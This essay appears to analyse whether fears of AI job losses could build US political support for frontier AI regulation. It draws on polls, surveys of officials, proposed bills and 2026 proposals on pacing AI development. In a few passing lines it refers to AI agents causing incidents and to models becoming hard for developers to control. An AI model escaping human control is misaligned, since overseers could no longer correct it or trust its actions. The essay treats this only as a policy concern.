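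The evidence that unions make workers less likely to support right-wing populists is weaker. Equitable Growth bases this claim largely on the argument, made in a series of essays, that unions raise pay, give people a voice at work and bring together workers from different backgrounds, all of which should reduce the alienation that populists benefit from. This is plausible and fits what Piero Stanig said about the decline of unions and the turn to the right, but the essays mostly don't test whether joining a union changes how someone votes. People who join may already be more left-wing, and unionised jobs may attract different people or offer more security for other reasons.

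Unions can also lead their members towards populists. When the ILA reached a deal on automation in January 2025, its president, Harold Daggett, called Trump a hero and gave him full credit for the deal.

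## What job worries mean for governing more capable AI

Union contracts and laws on algorithmic management bind employers, so they wouldn't slow a company that is training a more capable model. Frontier AI regulation would slow it, but needs political support. Workers who fear for their jobs could provide some of that support if they also want AI companies to go more slowly.

Many Americans are concerned about both human control of AI and protecting workers. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as Labow reports. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was too fast (76% versus 54%). About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans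 think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both priorities.

### How far the two concerns overlap

The published figures don't include how many people gave high priority to both goals, but if exactly 80% prioritised each one, at least 60% must have prioritised both. This is because the 20% who didn't prioritise workers and the 20% who didn't prioritise human control make up at most 40% of people.

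This also means at most 20% of adults prioritised workers without prioritising human control. Talking about jobs would therefore give a campaign for safety rules few new people to win over. It might help more by making existing supporters care enough to change their vote.

However, respondents could call every goal important. Most also wanted the government to prioritise economic growth, which might conflict with slowing AI down. At least 16% of adults (80% minus 64%) wanted human control but did not think AI was developing too fast, so support for human control isn't the same as support for a slowdown.

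Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who worries mainly about job losses, including his own, and can picture self-driving trucks running day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots. But he didn't think he could do anything to control AI, so neither worry had led him to support a policy.

### Does job worry predict support for frontier rules?

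To learn how job worries affect support for governing more capable AI, researchers would need to ask the same people about their jobs and about measures such as licensing or a slowdown, then account for political party and general distrust. No published study seems to have done exactly that. Grant, Green and Evans address part of the question in *New Technology, New Employment Threat*, which compares how AI at people's own work and worries about the national economy affect demand for AI regulation in Britain and the United States.

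The best available evidence is about regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, with country averages ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

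People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for society scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. This gap, about 0.39 standard deviations, is adjusted for age, education, income, occupation, left-right ideology, and trust in government and technology companies, so general distrust can't easily explain it. Ideology and trust in government made no clear difference of their own.

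The question about risk concerned "human society", which could bring to mind surveillance or war as easily as unemployment. Occupation, which might capture job worry more directly, didn't predict support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in all kinds of work share the worry about displacement. Their occupational groups may also have been too broad to show a difference, since a translator and a dentist would both count as professionals.

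Age differences also suggest that the people most worried about their jobs are not necessarily the ones who most want regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, and in Gallup's survey, younger workers were more worried about their jobs. Yet support for regulation in the seven countries rose with age, and people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35.

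#### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulations and had them choose one from each pair. Each regulation aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each respondent judged three pairs about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

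| Feature of the regulation | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +0.6 (not significant) | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International instead of national | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance that a respondent chose the regulation. People who expected workplace AI to harm them had a stronger preference for safety than people who expected to benefit. This result comes closest to showing that people who worry about their own work are more likely to support safety rules.

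The comparison doesn't show that job worries lead people to support frontier regulation. It doesn't adjust for party or distrust, and "safety against AI harms" at work could easily mean protection from dismissal. Licensing a frontier model also requires a government authority, but respondents had no clear preference for government over technology firms to write workplace rules. Someone who wants protection at work may be content for companies to provide it.

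Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these characteristics, but an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over firms. If AI threatens jobs like theirs first, as the newer exposure indexes suggest, the people who lose most may start out as weaker supporters of safety rules.

Politics seems to matter more in Germany. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people that measured fears of job loss and of losing control separately. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate. The link with perceived adequacy is almost circular, because people who think the rules aren't strict enough presumably want rules.

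Americans who worry about job losses often want different amounts of regulation. In a Verasight survey, 78% of respondents were concerned about job losses, and this was the most consistent result across demographic groups. But Democrats wanted considerably stronger regulation than Republicans did.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Elected officials show a similar pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both surveys, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of local jobs between 2025 and 2050, and 17% expected it to increase them. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations about AI's effects, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to address those effects.

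| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points has a margin of error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, when AI had taken few jobs. Officials can evidently become much more supportive of regulation before large job losses occur.

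Worry about jobs may not have been the reason. More officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) than expected it to reduce local employment. Most officials also supported retraining (76%) and rules to make deployed AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). A basic income was the only proposal that most of them opposed (58% against, 24% in favour).

The safety question was about systems already in use, so an official could agree and still oppose limits on training new ones. 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests many of these opinions could change.

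### What job worry could add

The case for a broad coalition is that slower development could benefit people with different worries about AI. A safety researcher would have longer to test a model, and a worker might have longer before an employer used it to replace her, so both could support slower development without agreeing about which danger is worse.

People who feel secure can also worry about job losses. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports on a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters conducted for Working Families Power, a progressive group. The poll found that 73% worried about AI causing job losses in the United States, and 62% were concerned that AI would affect them or people close to them. A retired father may want AI to slow down because his daughter can't find her first job.

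Some politicians already connect job worries with governing more capable AI. Bernie Sanders, who has warned of mass job losses, also wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

But worried workers may be satisfied with policies that don't restrict frontier AI development. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall examines three years of AI bills in US state legislatures. Most bills about work restricted surveillance of employees or automated decisions about hiring and firing. Democrats wrote most of these, while Republicans preferred bills to collect data, report effects on jobs and plan for the workforce. None of these measures would affect how developers train models, nor would most of the laws unions have sought.

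AI companies have also made proposals. Hall describes an OpenAI paper that suggests a 32-hour working week without a pay cut, a national wealth fund paid for partly by AI companies, and a robot tax. Anthropic has floated wealth funds, help for workers displaced by automation, and taxes on computing power. Most of these proposals would share the gains from AI rather than delay it, although a high enough tax on computing power could slow development.

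Some forms of compensation might make slower development less popular. If a wealth fund held shares in AI companies and paid every citizen a dividend, voters would have a reason to want those companies to grow faster. A government that relied on a robot tax would lose revenue if employers stopped buying robots.

Worry about jobs might also fade. If unemployment stays low, people who supported a slowdown to protect jobs may decide they were wrong to worry and stop listening to the campaigners who warned them. Those campaigners could still be right about the danger of losing control of AI, but they would have based their case partly on job losses that didn't happen.

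### Has the backlash begun?

Hall argues that Americans are anxious about AI but that a real backlash, with concrete demands for punitive policies, had not begun by May 2026. AI wasn't among the 20 issues that mattered most to voters, state bills on work were modest, and the parties disagreed on the details of regulation. He predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI for it.

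Hall calls the two-point figure arbitrary but bases it on research on elections. Recent estimates suggest the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment. Donald Trump would have lost the 2024 election with two points less of the vote. But these estimates come mainly from periods when output and employment fell together, and Hall expects AI to cut jobs while the economy grows. Voters in that situation might be angrier, because they could see other people getting rich.

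The estimates also measure how voters punish a president's party, not what they want done about AI. An opposition party could win because of job losses and then respond with unemployment benefits rather than AI regulation.

The unemployment rate may be the wrong statistic to watch, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, yet economists expected unemployment of only 6%, as Hall notes. If unemployment started at 5%, the number of adults with work would fall from about 59 in every 100 (62 × 0.95) to about 52 (55 × 0.94). Unemployment would rise by only one point, half of what Hall thinks would trigger a backlash. AI wouldn't be responsible for all of the fall in employment, but a large loss of work could barely change the unemployment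 rate.

Events in the rest of 2026 supported Hall on jobs but raised doubts about his wider claim. AI drove few people's votes in November, as he would have expected. Yet voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot contest, which looks like a concrete and punitive demand. Hall anticipated this objection, citing an argument that such opposition is more about unwanted buildings than about AI. This argument is partly convincing, since a warehouse that raised electricity bills might also have been unpopular.

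His theory explains events in Congress less well. In September, amid widespread alarm, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Later that week, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It cited whistleblower accounts and the summer's incidents involving AI agents, but made no demand about jobs.

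Demand for strict rules on AI can grow even without widespread job losses, at least among politicians and campaign groups. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where support for regulation has responded strongly to perceived risk and to events. A serious accident may build more support for regulating frontier AI than several years of slowly rising unemployment.

### Safety rules may come too late

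If politicians wait for job losses before they regulate frontier AI, the rules will take effect only after three delays:

date rules apply = date job losses become obvious + time to pass a law + time before the law applies

The table uses invented figures to compare a gradual path with a sudden one. In both scenarios, Congress starts work on a law once unemployment has risen by Hall's two points and passes it a year later, and most of the law applies after another 18 months.

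| | Gradual path | Sudden path |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in unemployment because of AI | 0.4 points a year from January 2027 | 2 points between July 2029 and January 2030 |
| Two-point rise reached | January 2032 | January 2030 |
| Law passes | January 2033 | January 2031 |
| Most rules apply | July 2034 | July 2032 |

On the sudden path, the public reacts quickly, but only after the technology has arrived. If the system that started replacing workers in July 2029 was also dangerous, its developer could run it for three years before most of the rules applied. Congress might move faster in an emergency, but it would have little time to work out which rules were worth having.

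If automation is gradual, voters and politicians have more time to learn, and rules could be ready before the most dangerous systems exist. But a slow rise in unemployment is easier to blame on interest rates, trade or a bad year, and hiring freezes leave fewer obvious victims than layoffs. The government might spend those years expanding retraining and benefits, and so satisfy the demand for action without addressing frontier AI development.

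Safety problems can also come before job losses because developers use new models internally before releasing them. A model could already be hard to control at that stage, before it can replace translators or accountants at other companies. The coalition that wrote to the Senate complained that companies had not been fully open about safety incidents with unreleased models.

Hall proposes laws that take effect automatically. For example, AI companies could agree in advance to share their profits if unemployment reached a certain level. An unemployment trigger suits compensation well, because people need the money once they have lost work. It would be a poor trigger for safety rules, which would need to depend on what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out AI research without supervision.

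When people expect automation to arrive could matter a great deal if the public will support early rules only if it expects losses. But Menon and Zhang's forecasts barely changed those expectations, so a campaign can't count on winning support by announcing an early date.

### The proposals of late 2026

The main proposals of late 2026 mostly concern safety. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much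 stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei has also given some of the starkest warnings about jobs. According to Hall, he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Yet Anthropic's main suggestions for helping displaced workers are taxes, funds and adjustment assistance, which are separate from his plan for pacing development.

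A wait of 90 days would do little for most workers. The worker in the present-value model, who expects automation to cost her $20,000 a year from year 3, would gain about $4,200 if one wait delayed automation by 90 days. Four such waits would be worth about $17,000 to her, but only if employers also adopted the technology a year later. A worker whose employer can already replace her with an existing model would gain nothing.

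Three bills in Congress go further than earlier ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, and independent organisations do the testing |
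| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model, and independent organisations do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a worker who wants more time might support. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into building them. The centre could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Any protection for jobs would be a side effect, and the centre could lift the limits once it judged the models safe, even if they could replace millions of people.

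Hashim and colleagues think timing is the bill's biggest problem. The government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The emergency orders would matter most if change came suddenly.

The bills' supporters don't rely much on job worries. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a safety measure. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, mentions economic disruption but writes mostly about existential danger and developers losing control of AI agents.

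#### A bill that combined jobs and safety

An earlier proposal did cover both subjects. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also have required disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Disclosure wouldn't prevent layoffs, but it would help show whether AI caused them, which Hall thinks matters for a backlash.

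The combination didn't unite the groups that might have wanted each part. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Some of that opposition had little to do with jobs or safety standards. The draft would have blocked certain state laws on AI development for three years. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said this didn't justify overriding the states.

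In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the first version of the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. That version covered audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It seems to have left out the layoff disclosures. A narrower bill is easier to negotiate, but it gives people who mainly fear losing their jobs less reason to call their representatives.

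#### What opponents reply

Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains why China also matters to people who care only about safety. Chinese companies already produce models close to the frontier, so if American developers paused alone, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Such a pause might not protect jobs either, because American employers could replace their staff with Chinese models unless the law stopped them. LawAI concludes that any practical plan to pace AI has to include a policy on China.

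The public seems less concerned about competing with China than Trump is. Slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll gave it high priority, while about eight in ten gave high priority to protecting workers. But Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did, and a slowdown would probably need some Republican votes. Only one Republican had backed the SAFE AI Act by early December.

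David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written with large companies' help would protect them from smaller competitors. The charge could appeal to workers who distrust AI companies, especially when the person proposing the rules runs one. But a rule can benefit both a large developer and the public, and the strongest parts of the SAFE AI Act would impose liability and outside control on the large companies.

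Many adults also distrust the people who would write the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A worker who wants AI to slow down could believe that Congress would let the companies shape any law, and decide it is safer to ask for a job guarantee in her next contract.
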